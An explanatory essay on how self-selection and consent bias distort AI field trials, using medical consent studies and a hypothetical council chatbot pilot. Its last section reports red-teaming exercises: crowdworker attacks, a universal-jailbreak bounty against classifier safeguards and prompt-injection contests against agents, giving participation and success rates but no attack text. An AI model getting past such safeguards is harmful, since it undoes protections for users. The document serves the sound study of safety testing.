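# Self-selection and consent bias in field trials of AI systems

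## How people and tasks enter a trial, and how that biases the result

In a field trial of an AI system, real people use the system or try to make it misbehave, and researchers record what happens. Almost all such trials depend on people who agreed to take part. Self-selection occurs when people choose whether to enter a study or which tasks to submit to it. This can bias the result when the choice is related to what the researchers measure. For example, if the employees who sign up to test a chatbot are the ones who already like chatbots, their opinions are a poor guide to what the rest of the staff would think of it. The rest of the staff still belong to the target population, the full set of people, tasks or systems that a claim covers, but the researchers have no data on them.

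Some field trials are designed to find failures. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm. Other trials measure uplift, the change in what a person can do, or how fast, because of access to AI. Measuring uplift requires a control condition, in which people work without the AI system. Most uplift studies are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which researchers randomly assign people to conditions. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that red teaming often lacks the controlled structure that a reliable causal estimate requires. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each user of a live product one of two versions and compares what the two groups do.

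"Uplift" also has narrower and looser uses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. OpenAI has used the word for gains from one model version to the next, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for such trials.

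Participants in this research are usually volunteers. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies, which had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. The researchers mostly used convenience sampling, recruiting people they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct contact.

### The stages of a pilot

Suppose a council employs 1,000 caseworkers who write letters to people claiming benefits. It wants to know what the staff think of a chatbot that drafts the letters, and how much time it would save. The council uses the staff newsletter to announce an eight-week pilot. All numbers here are invented.

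| Stage | Caseworkers left | Who or what might go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole staff | 1,000 | |
| Hear of the pilot | 700 | People who skip the newsletter, night staff |
| Sign up | 300 | The overworked, the wary, people on leave |
| Choose letters to use in the pilot | 300 | Awkward or sensitive letters |
| Stay to week eight | 250 | People whom the chatbot irritated |
| Let the council analyse their logs | 200 | People who fear monitoring |

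The council's choice of channel excluded the 300 who never heard of the pilot, and the effect on the data can be the same as if they had refused. Real trials also recruit through limited channels. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, recruited participants around Boston through advertisements at universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events.

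Another 400 caseworkers heard about the trial and did not join. This is nonresponse, which occurs when invited people do not take part or do not answer. In *Role of survey response rates on valid inference*, a study of HIV surveys, Marino and Pagano (2018) count both people who were away when the interviewer called and people who declined a blood test. Self-selection is only the part of nonresponse that comes from choice. The terms of entry also affect that choice. The Boston researchers accepted only people who were available for the whole study and agreed to let chance decide whether they would get the AI.

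People who join a trial may also choose which of their tasks to include. A caseworker, for example, may submit her routine letters but hold back one to a bereaved claimant. Between 30% and 50% of software developers told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, according to a February 2026 update quoted in the essay *Cyborg evals*. Even a trial with representative participants can therefore have an unrepresentative set of tasks.

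Dropout is the loss of people who did join. Unlike nonrespondents, these people have encountered the system, so their leaving may be a reaction to it. The same can happen with individual tasks. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) distinguish two problems with using human raters to score AI outputs. The available raters may differ from the system's eventual users, as when young, educated crowdworkers stand in for the older users of a healthcare chatbot. Raters may also abandon the job or decline to score highly sensitive content. If they skip the outputs they would have rated least safe, the average safety score will be too high.

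Dropout can be low. The Boston participants, who earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, attended an average of 37 of the 39 available sessions. But a study that admits only people who can commit to every session excludes some people who would otherwise have dropped out, and they are not recorded as dropouts.

The last step is permission to use the data. Consent bias is the error that arises when people who agree to participate, or to let their data be used, differ from people who do not. Song (2024), in *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research*, gives distrust of researchers and difficulty in understanding the study as reasons people withhold consent. Caseworkers in the pilot decide whether to give permission twice, at sign-up and again for the use of their logs. Fifty caseworkers who finished the pilot refuse the second time.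 If they used the chatbot much as the others did, their refusal makes the dataset smaller without causing consent bias at that step.

A report on the pilot could truthfully state either that 83% of participants completed it or that 20% of the caseworkers are in the analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to define "screened", "enrolled", "completed" and "analyzed", partly because each term has its own denominator.

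### The bias in an average

At the end of the pilot the council asks how far people would trust the chatbot to draft a letter, from 0 to 10. The 200 caseworkers in the data average 7. Suppose the other 800 would have averaged 4. The true staff average weights each group by its share:

0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.6

The council's figure of 7 is 2.4 points too high. Subtracting the weighted average from the participants' mean gives the general rule, which Marino and Pagano use in the form of an absolute size:

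bias = (1 − response rate) × (participants' mean − non-participants' mean)

Here that is 0.8 × (7 − 4) = 2.4. The response rate in the formula must be the share of the whole target population that ends up in the data (20% here), not the larger share of people who signed up.

The two factors multiply, so the bias is zero if either one is zero. If the absent 800 would also have averaged 7, a 20% response causes no bias. A survey that reaches 90% of the staff with a gap of 3 points between the groups is off by 0.3, while one that reaches 20% with a gap of a quarter of a point is off by 0.2. Survey methodologists accept that a high response rate lowers the risk of bias but a low one does not necessarily produce it, as *Survey sampling design in wave 1 of the Global Flourishing Study* notes. Bias arises only if entry is related to the outcome, and the response rate does not show whether it is.

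Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts for interviews, and 16 (about 30%) agreed. Only one participant came from an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach more. The shortage of industry participants doesn't matter for questions that academic and industry researchers would answer alike, but it probably does for questions about how companies run their confidential studies.

### What randomising secures

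The council also wants to know how much time the chatbot saves. It randomly assigns half of the 300 volunteers to use the chatbot and half to keep writing by hand. The difference in minutes per letter is the estimated effect.

Internal validity is whether a study gives the right answer for the people and tasks in it. External validity is whether that answer holds for the target population. Drawing lots protects internal validity because, on average, it spreads enthusiasm, typing speed and everything else that might affect the result evenly across the two halves, whether or not anyone measured it. It cannot protect external validity, because the other 700 caseworkers are already out of the trial when the council draws lots. However the council divides the volunteers, the result cannot show how the chatbot would have worked for those 700.

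Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, algebraically split the error of an estimated effect into a part that comes from who is in the sample and a part that comes from imbalance between the arms. Random assignment brings the second part to zero on average but does not change the first. Their example is a trial of two breast cancer treatments in 237 women, all of whom had agreed to take part and were able to travel to the US National Institutes of Health for follow-up. Checking whether the results of the randomised trials also held in ordinary care required data from outside the trials. A later government study of patients in ordinary care found that they did.

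Unlike refusal to join, dropout can also undermine internal validity. If the caseworkers with the worst backlogs quit the group writing by hand while similar caseworkers stay in the chatbot group, the two groups no longer match, which defeats the purpose of assigning them by lottery.

### The bias in an effect

Assume that the losses in the pilot left the two halves comparable, and that the 200 caseworkers in the analysis save 10 minutes a letter. The effect for the whole staff is again a weighted average. Chan (2016), in *Partially Identified Treatment Effects for Generalizability*, writes it in this form:

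population effect = share inside × effect inside + share outside × effect outside

If the other 800 would save only 5 minutes, the population effect is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 minutes, and the trial overstates the saving. If they would save 15 minutes, the population effect is 14 minutes, and the trial understates it. If the chatbot would slow them down by 5 minutes, perhaps because they would check every line of every draft, the population effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 minutes. The council would then be buying a tool that slows its staff down on average, because a sound experiment showed a saving.

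A trial measures the effect on volunteers but not on those who stayed out, and volunteers often have very little weight in the population effect. Chan's example is a trial of a new pupil assessment system in Indiana. Fifty-six schools volunteered, and 34 of them were randomly chosen to get the system. The state had 1,514 such schools, so the effect on volunteers has under 4% of the weight in the population effect. There were also reasons to expect the effect to differ in the other schools. For example, some may have stayed out because they already had an assessment system, and a second one might do less for them.

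Selection does not bias the estimate when the average effect is the same for people inside and outside the trial. Some caseworkers may save 20 minutes and others none, as long as the size of the saving is unrelated to who enters. Imai and colleagues note that the selection error also disappears if the trial includes the entire population or if the claim is restricted to the people in the sample. Adding volunteers gives a more precise estimate of the effect among volunteers, but it does not remove the error unless nearly everyone is included.

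A sample can meet this condition without meeting the one for an average, or the reverse. Suppose the 200 volunteers are fast writers who need 30 minutes a letter by hand and 20 with the chatbot, while the other 800 staff would go from 45 minutes to 35. The volunteers average 20 minutes with the chatbot, but the whole staff would average 32. The estimated saving of 10 minutes is still correct for the whole staff. As a percentage, however, the saving is biased, because 10 minutes is a third of the volunteers' time by hand and less than a quarter of the staff's. A council that reported "letters take a third less time" would therefore overstate the saving for its staff.

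For some safety questions, the share of the target population inside the trial is zero. Paskov and colleagues report that the people of greatest interest in misuse studies, such as malicious actors, are often impossible to recruit, so researchers use students or professionals instead. The measured effect then has zero weight in the formula, and any conclusion about the target population depends on the argument that the participants resemble the people they replace.

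The direction of the bias depends on who stays out of the trial. If volunteers are more practised with AI than their colleagues, the trial will probably overstate the benefit. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift in people who had never used such tools. The trial will understate the benefit if the people with the heaviest caseloads have the most to gain but no time to sign up. Both biases can occur at different stages of the same pilot and partly cancel out.

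Song recounts a dispute among medical researchers over how much consent bias matters in practice. One side argued that its harm is overestimated and that statistics can correct it. The other replied that its direction and size vary too much between studies for that. The formulas give some support to the reply, since the gap between participants and non-participants is specific to each outcome. For example, results from the council's volunteers could overestimate the staff's trust in the chatbot and, if overworked staff didn't volunteer, underestimate the time it would save.

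## What medicine has measured about people who consent

The size of consent bias depends on how participants differ from everyone else, which researchers cannot measure if they have data only on participants. In medicine, hospitals keep records on patients whether or not they join a study, so researchers can sometimes compare participants with non-participants directly. They can also randomly assign people to different forms of invitation and compare who joins in response to each.

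### Opt-in and opt-out invitations

Under an opt-in procedure, people take part only if they actively say yes, while under an opt-out procedure, researchers go ahead, or keep in touch, unless people say no. In *Recruiting patients to medical research*, Junghans, Feder and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 510 patients with angina, a chest pain caused by heart disease, to one of the two procedures when inviting them to a heart study. The patients came from two general practices in England and were not told about the comparison. Opt-in patients had to return a card or phone, and those who did nothing got one reminder letter. Opt-out patients learned that a researcher would contact them after two weeks unless they declined, and a researcher then phoned those who hadn't. Of the opt-in patients, 38% came to the clinic, compared with 50% of the opt-out patients.

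The opt-out patients who came were in poorer health. Angina limited the daily activities of 20% of them, against 9% of the opt-in patients, and 82% were on treatment for it, against 69%. The two samples did not differ in age, sex or ethnicity. The gap in health between patients who would opt in and those who would not is probably larger, because the opt-out sample included both.

The phone calls complicate the result, since personal contact raises response under any procedure. Junghans and colleagues answer that opt-in rules forbid such calls, so their trial compares the procedures as ethics committees apply them. The trial therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the default. They also considered whether the calls had pressured people into agreeing, but patients in both arms kept their appointments at about the same rate. Half of the opt-out patients still never came, and the researchers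 knew little more than the age and sex of those who stayed away, so they could not tell how closely either sample resembled the full group of 510 patients.

There is little other evidence on how much opt-out invitations help when taking part requires effort. A 2026 review, *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials*, estimates that they raise recruitment by 19 percentage points, with a margin of error from 3 to 35 points, and rates the evidence as low certainty. The estimate comes from a single Australian study of 152 patients, *Impact of privacy legislation on the number and characteristics of people* recruited for research, in which the opt-in method recruited 47%.

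The gap is far larger when people only have to agree. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) describes an Australian study in which a team led by Berry randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to opt-in or opt-out requests to link their children's vaccination and hospital records. The team obtained consent from 21% of the opt-in group and 96% of the opt-out group. Mothers with a university education were over three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16. In the opt-out group, consent was not significantly related to education or income.

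In a Dutch trial of consent procedures, almost all the patients who didn't give signed consent had failed to return the form rather than refused. Rebers, Vermeulen and colleagues (2016), in *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures*, compared ways of getting consent for research on tissue left over from operations and tests at six hospitals. They did not ask the 1,319 patients for permission to include them in the trial, partly because the patients who agreed would have been the ones already interested in research. Of the 440 patients who had to sign and return a form, 267 did so, one refused and 172 never sent it back. Another 434 patients got similar information but had to return a form only if they objected, and one did.

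A lack of objections is still weak evidence that patients agree. A third group in the same trial received the hospitals' usual opt-out procedure, in which nobody told patients about the research in person. No patient in that group objected, but only 31% of those who later answered a questionnaire felt well informed, compared with about 70% in the other two groups.

In the group that had to sign, 73% of the people who answered the questionnaire had also returned their consent form, compared with 61% of the whole group. People who respond to one request tend to respond to the next, so if the council in the earlier example surveyed its staff to learn why so many ignored the chatbot pilot, it would hear disproportionately from people who had joined.

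### Differences without a fixed direction

At Geneva's university hospital, unlike in the angina trial, people who opted in were generally less healthy than those who didn't. *REPRESENT* (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) followed up 44,819 recent inpatients whom the hospital had asked by post for general permission to use their records. Of these, 10,299 (23%) signed, 2,761 refused, and 28,676 received the letter but never answered.

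The signers were older than the patients who never answered, with a median age of 54 against 44, and more of them were Swiss (64% against 48%). They also had more chronic illness: 25.4% of signers scored from 1 to 4 on the Charlson index, which measures serious long-term conditions, compared with 17.1% of non-responders. Cancer was almost twice as common among signers, but dementia and drug abuse were less common. Age may account for much of the difference in illness, because two indices of chronic illness gave opposite results once Bosmani and colleagues adjusted for age and other characteristics. None of these comparisons include the 2,761 people who refused, because the hospital's data protection policy kept their records out of the study.

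One possible reason for the contrast with the angina patients is what each study asked of people. Coming to a clinic is hard for someone with severe angina. Signing a form at home is easier, and patients who had often dealt with the Geneva hospital were more likely to do it.

Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009), in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, looked for a general pattern across 17 studies. Of 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% agreed to the use of their records, with rates from 37% to 93% in individual studies. Consenters and non-consenters often differed, but the differences were not consistent across studies. Women were more likely than men to consent in two studies, less likely in four, and equally likely in six. All six studies that measured health found a difference between participants and non-participants. Participants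 had more illness or disability in two and less disability in two, and the other two had mixed results.

The later review by de Man and colleagues covers 15 studies and concludes that opt-in procedures cause more consent bias than opt-out ones. The evidence for that is thin, because only two of the studies used an opt-out procedure, and Berry's, the only one to use both procedures, did not test whether the bias differed between them. The review's average opt-in rate of 84% is also a poor guide for a new study, because two large studies supply about two thirds of the people in it. Individual opt-in studies obtained consent from between 19% and 99% of patients. How people are asked seems to matter a great deal. On average, 57% of people consented to requests by post and 86% to spoken requests.

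### When consent is related to the outcome

Differences in age or nationality bias a result only if they are related to what the study measures. A more direct test is to compare the outcome itself between people who consent and people who decline. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026) did this for prostate cancer in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*. Staff at a US veterans' hospital had asked 2,202 men having a first prostate biopsy to join a study that required a blood sample and written consent, and 1,238 (56%) agreed. The researchers could also see the biopsy results of the other 964, because an ethics board had let them review medical charts without consent.

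The biopsy found cancer in 58% of the men who consented and 69% of those who did not. Applying the formula for the bias in an average:

0.44 × (58 − 69) ≈ −5 percentage points

A study limited to consenters would have reported a cancer rate of 58%, when the rate among all the men was 63%. Checking the usual background characteristics would have given researchers little warning of this difference, because the median age was 64 in both groups and the racial mix was almost the same.

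Zheng and colleagues also compared the odds of cancer, which are the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it. After adjustment for age, race and clinical measurements, consenters' odds were 0.41 times those of the other men. That figure may overstate the gap, since separate analyses by race gave ratios closer to 1 (equal odds), with 0.78 for Black patients and 0.53 for all others. Consenters had less low-grade cancer only among the non-Black patients, so a study of consenters alone would have exaggerated the racial difference in low-grade cancer.

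A high consent rate does not rule out this kind of bias. A New Zealand breast cancer registry included in the review by de Man and colleagues had consent from about 90% of women with invasive cancer. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 13% of the women without consent on file and 3% of those with it. Data from only the women with consent therefore understate the share of such cases by about one percentage point, but they omit about a third of the women whose cancer had spread. Some of these women may be missing because they were never asked for consent, not because they refused.

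Macleod and Watt studied breast cancer care in Scotland by reviewing women's records at a time when this did not require consent. They later asked the women for consent to a questionnaire study. When they reran their analysis on only the women who consented, it contained no information about women whose cancer was locally advanced or had spread when they first sought care (*The impact of consent on observational research*, 2008). Weighting, which counts some participants more than others so that the sample resembles the target population, cannot correct for this because the sample includes none of these women.

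### Healthy volunteers

People who volunteer for demanding health research tend to be healthier than the general population, which epidemiologists call the healthy-volunteer effect. In studies of medical records, the direction of the difference varies. The best-known example of the effect is UK Biobank, a research database with health information on about half a million people. Its organisers invited some 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and about 5.5% took part. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) found that participants lived in less deprived areas than the general population and were less likely to smoke or be obese. At ages 70 to 74, death rates were 46% lower among male participants and 56% lower among female participants than among men and women in general.

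Such a sample can distort relationships between variables as well as averages, although researchers used to argue that it could still give correct relationships, such as the one between smoking and disease. Two studies have tested this for UK Biobank by weighting its participants to match more representative data. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) used the UK census to check 21 relationships between characteristics such as age, education and self-reported health, and found that some had the wrong sign in UK Biobank. Older participants in UK Biobank reported better health than younger ones, while older people in the census reported worse health, possibly because frail older people rarely volunteered for UK Biobank.

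Weighting removed 87% of the bias on average but reduced precision. The weighted sample was only as informative as a representative sample about a third of its size. The 87% figure is a favourable one, because the census supplied both the characteristics used to build the weights and the relationships used to judge them. It is unknown how well the weights would correct a relationship involving something the census doesn't record.

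In the other study, *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023) estimated how much genes account for differences in a trait. Weighting changed these estimates by at most 5 percentage points, but it made a larger difference to the estimated genetic links between traits, especially social and behavioural ones. So a group of volunteers that is nearly adequate for one question can be misleading for another.

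Healthy volunteers also distort comparisons between people who use a programme and people who don't. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) studied a scheme of health screening and wellness activities at the University of Illinois. Nearly 5,000 employees enrolled in the study, and the researchers randomly chose which of them could join the scheme. Employees who took part had lower medical spending and healthier habits than those who did not, much as earlier studies of wellness programmes had reported. But they had already spent less and had healthier habits in the year before the scheme began.

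In the random comparison, by contrast, being offered the scheme had raised the rate of health screening after more than two years but had no significant effect on medical spending, other health behaviour, productivity or self-reported health. The margins of error were narrow enough to rule out 84% of the earlier published estimates for spending and absence from work. The equivalent mistake in an AI pilot would be to compare the output of staff who chose to use a chatbot with that of colleagues who did not, and to credit the chatbot with the difference. Randomisation prevented this mistake for the employees in the Illinois study, but it did not correct for who enrolled, and most of the roughly 12,500 invited employees never did.

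A review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, is more reassuring about trials. Vist, Bryant and colleagues (2008) gathered more than 80 studies that compared patients in randomised trials with similar patients who received similar treatment outside them. On average, the two groups had similar outcomes, which suggests that being in a trial does not in itself do patients much good or harm. The review is weaker evidence about self-selection, because it deliberately looked for non-participants who resembled the participants, and critics of volunteer trials worry about the non-participants who differ.

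### The dispute over how much consent bias matters

In the dispute that Song recounts, Rothstein and Shoben (2013) argued in *Does Consent Bias Research?* that consent bias is overstated and can usually be corrected. They added that it is reasonable to accept any remaining bias in order to conduct research ethically. That is a moral judgement, and someone could agree with it while believing that the bias is large.

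They supported the factual claims with a hypothetical study of whether blood donors exercise more than other people. In one of their calculations, 90% of donors and 70% of non-donors consent. A short formula shows what such differences do to the result. Let *a* be the consent rate among donors who exercise, *b* among donors who don't, *c* among non-donors who exercise, and *d* among people who do neither. Then:

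odds ratio among consenters = odds ratio among everyone × (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*)

Suppose that donating and exercising are in fact unrelated, so that the true odds ratio is 1. The consent rates below are invented.

| *a* (both) | *b* (donate only) | *c* (exercise only) | *d* (neither) | Odds ratio among consenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 0.84 |
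| 90% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 0.33 |

In the first row, many people refuse, but the odds ratio is still correct because exercisers are twice as likely to consent as others among both donors and non-donors. The study would still overstate how many people exercise. In the last row, nearly everyone in three of the four groups consents, but the study wrongly finds that donors exercise much less than other people.

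*Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian, 2016) argues that Rothstein and Shoben obtained small biases because they tried only a few of the possible scenarios. It cites a reply by Groenwold and colleagues, who showed that other consent rates in the same hypothetical study produce very large biases. They added that nobody can know which scenario is real, because researchers have no data on blood donation or exercise among people who refuse consent. Statistical correction therefore has to rely on other recorded characteristics.

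The critics have the stronger factual case. In the prostate study, an outcome differed by 11 points between groups of nearly the same age and racial mix, so correcting for age and race would have removed little of the difference. But the critics have not shown that consent bias is usually large. The studies that measured it may not be typical, because they were often set up after someone suspected a problem.

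### Research without consent

One way to avoid consent bias is not to ask for consent. US rules let an ethics board waive written consent when a study poses no more than minimal risk and would be impracticable otherwise. Researchers must also give participants further information where appropriate. Whether bias makes a study "impracticable" is open to interpretation. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* reviews how researchers use the word and finds that some include bias. The Dutch code of conduct is more explicit and, according to de Man and colleagues, allows an exception when asking would produce a low or selective response that researchers cannot correct for.

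Cost is another argument for waivers. *Ethical issues in implementation research* (Hutton, Eccles and Grimshaw, 2008) cites a study that spent a quarter of its funds on obtaining consent and still reached only 50% participation. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that when German authorities began to require consent for entries in Hamburg's cancer registry, registrations fell by 70% and research on the registry stopped. They argue that people have a duty to help others when doing so is almost no burden, and that this duty justifies using existing records without consent if the risk is minimal.

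Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, argues that the mere possibility of consent bias is a weak reason to make participation compulsory, and that the harms of doing so go beyond leaked data. Surveys indicate that 12% to 15% of patients already withhold information from health workers because of privacy worries. If compulsory research made more patients do so, the records would include everyone but leave out more facts about them.

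Public opinion might settle whether research without consent is acceptable, but researchers mostly learn about it from volunteers. In *Let's get the best quality research we can*, Hill, Turner and colleagues (2013) held discussions with 19 older British men, of about 320 invited. The participants were more willing to accept research without consent after a presentation on selection bias. The men who never replied to the invitation may well include those most protective of their privacy.

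As a compromise for studies that cannot get a waiver, Kho and colleagues recommend collecting a few important facts about every eligible person and comparing participants with non-participants while recruitment is still under way. Researchers can then change how they recruit if a group is missing.

### Applying this to trials of AI systems

The council could follow that advice. It already knows the caseload and length of service of all 1,000 caseworkers, so it could check after a week whether the busiest were signing up. It could also book everyone an introductory session they could decline, which would probably bring in people who would never have answered a newsletter. But employees may find it harder than patients to say no, and a reluctant participant might use the chatbot as little as possible.

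Medical studies have not produced a rule for predicting the direction of consent bias, and there is no reason to expect an equivalent of the healthy volunteer in every AI trial.

Medical researchers can also look up facts that AI researchers cannot. The veterans' biopsies existed whether or not the men signed a form. A caseworker who stays out of the pilot never writes a letter with the chatbot, so no record shows how much time it would have saved her. The council could compare how fast participants and non-participants write without the chatbot, but that difference may be quite unlike the difference in how much they would gain from using it. Most of the medical studies here have the same limit, since they measured who was missing and how ill those people were but did not test whether a treatment would have worked differently for them.

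One medical trial, described by Hutton and colleagues, avoided the problem by including reluctant doctors. It tested whether reminders and feedback would lead British family doctors to order fewer unnecessary X-rays, and it covered all 247 practices served by six radiology departments. The researchers told the doctors about the trial but did not ask for their consent, and received fewer than five complaints from over 1,000 doctors. The reminders cut X-ray requests by about 20%, and because no doctor had volunteered, enthusiasm could not have determined who was in the trial. An employer could introduce an AI tool team by team in the same way. But the researchers justified their approach by presenting the reminders as a low-risk improvement to the service, based on guidelines the profession had already adopted. That argument would be harder to make for a chatbot when the trial is meant to find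 out how it affects staff and claimants.

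## Who volunteers for red teaming and which failures they find

Most field trials need participants who resemble the target population, but organisers of red-teaming exercises usually want people who are exceptionally good at making an AI system fail. They still depend on people who agree to take part, and those people decide how hard to try and often which failures to look for. The recruitment method also affects who takes part and what they find. Organisers have paid crowdworkers, invited experts, offered bounties, run public competitions and sought out people with personal experience of a harm.

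### Crowdworkers and the topics they choose

In an early red-teaming exercise, the AI company Anthropic used crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 workers in the United States held 38,961 conversations in which they tried to get harmful replies from a chatbot. About 50 of them made about 80% of these attempts, an average of more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30.

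One way to express this concentration is to calculate how many equally active people would produce it. That number is 1 divided by the sum of each person's squared share of the attacks, and here it is below 80. The main results hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the most prolific and most effective workers, so the comparisons between the chatbots still hold. But the range of attacks in the dataset depends heavily on what about 50 people thought of trying.

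Little is known about those 50 workers. Only 115 of the 324 workers answered a survey about their background. Of these, 66% had a college degree, compared with 33% of the US population, but people who answer an optional survey may differ from those who ignore it. The survey was also anonymous, so the researchers could not link anyone's background to their attacks.

Anthropic encouraged workers to pick topics within their own risk tolerance instead of assigning them sensitive ones. This protected the workers, but it also meant that the most disturbing subjects were tested only if someone was willing to work on them. Reviewers later labelled a sample of the attacks by topic. Discrimination and offensive language were among the most common labels, while child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common. Risk tolerance may not be the main reason for this pattern, because the instructions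 asked workers to make the chatbot say obnoxious and offensive things.

The crowd also missed some types of attack for reasons unrelated to distress. The models' training data included computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, compared the topics of red-teaming conversations with those of real conversations that users had flagged for bad chatbot behavior. They sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: Anthropic's crowdworkers, a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON, their own testers at Google DeepMind, and the flagged conversations. They then sorted all the conversations into 20 groups by similarity. The table gives the share of each sample in five of these groups.

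| Topic | Crowdworkers | DEF CON | DeepMind testers | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25% | 2.1% |

Almost a third of the flagged conversations were about advice, a topic that all three red teams nearly ignored. Some of the differences have other causes, such as the DeepMind testers being unable to upload files, which limited what they could try with images. The flagged conversations are also a self-selected sample, since someone who gets a chatbot's help with a crime has little reason to flag the conversation. They are therefore a poor guide to how common misuse is, but they suggest that red teams overlook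 failures that annoy or mislead ordinary users.

A possible reason is how people in the field think about risk. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate red-teaming datasets, and concluded that practitioners tend to overlook the context in which people use a system and the needs of particular users. Red teaming comes from military and security work, where the threat is a hostile attacker, and this view of risk largely leaves out well-meaning users who get bad advice.

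Organisers can reduce the effect of volunteers' preferences by assigning topics. The DeepMind testers received randomly generated instructions specifying which rule to make the chatbot break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group to target. That is why gender and race bias is so prominent in their column. The exercise then covers what the organisers prioritise, and testers can still miss a failure that nobody thought to put in the instructions.

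Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them run by people and the rest automated. The instructions ranged in scope from any bad behaviour to a single named risk. They conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery."

Researchers also tested the effect of wording by giving an AI attacker 45 versions of instructions based on five real exercises. Very general and very specific descriptions of a risk led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Including examples was associated with more successful attacks, and defining the harm with fewer. People may respond differently, particularly volunteers who can ignore an instruction they dislike.

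### Bounties and competitions

A bug bounty pays people for the flaws they find. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one in which Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red teamers, to attack a chatbot protected by classifiers, which are programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost every dangerous question in a field. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (margin of error 3,242 to 7,417), and none of them found one.

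Fewer than half of the people invited contributed much to that result. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), counts 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. This definition excludes people who tried briefly and gave up, and would also exclude anyone skilful enough to avoid being blocked.

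Although nobody found a universal jailbreak, participants did extract some harmful information. One report at first appeared to qualify for the prize, but the researchers traced it to an error in how they had deployed the system, not a weakness in the classifiers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a later bounty of up to $25,000, again for universal jailbreaks. Participants who want the money have good reason to ignore other failures they find.

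In February 2025 Anthropic opened an updated version of the system to the public for a week. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight test questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. The event may have succeeded because it attracted a wider range of people, but it could also have been because the classifiers were different, there were eight questions instead of ten, or an automatic grader gave participants quick feedback. Anthropic's later post *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak in the bug bounty programme, which probably refers to the public event.

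Anthropic reports that 339 people took part in the public event, but it counted only those who got past at least one question. 13,960 people tried the system. The four people who answered every question are 1.2% of the 339 and 0.03% of the 13,960. Anthropic used the smaller group because it reasonably wanted to see how the system performed against people with jailbreaking experience. But it identified those people by their success in the event itself, which makes the success rate higher than it would be if experience had been measured beforehand.

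*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were counted as active because they solved at least one of the 11 challenges. Among active players, the success rate was 98% on the easiest challenge and 34% on the hardest. The 98% figure was almost certain to be high, because anyone who failed every challenge was excluded. Among all registrants, the rates were 42% and 15%, but these can be too low because some registrants may never have attempted a challenge.

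Skill in the contest was very uneven. Seventy-two players solved all 11 challenges, while more than half of the registrants solved none. The pattern was similar in a larger competition, where people tried to manipulate AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They say a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

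Participants in such a competition also choose their targets. If the best attackers all went after the most famous model, it would look weaker than its rivals. To limit this, the organisers gave each model a random name that was different for each participant. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers. Participants could still switch to another model when they found one difficult.

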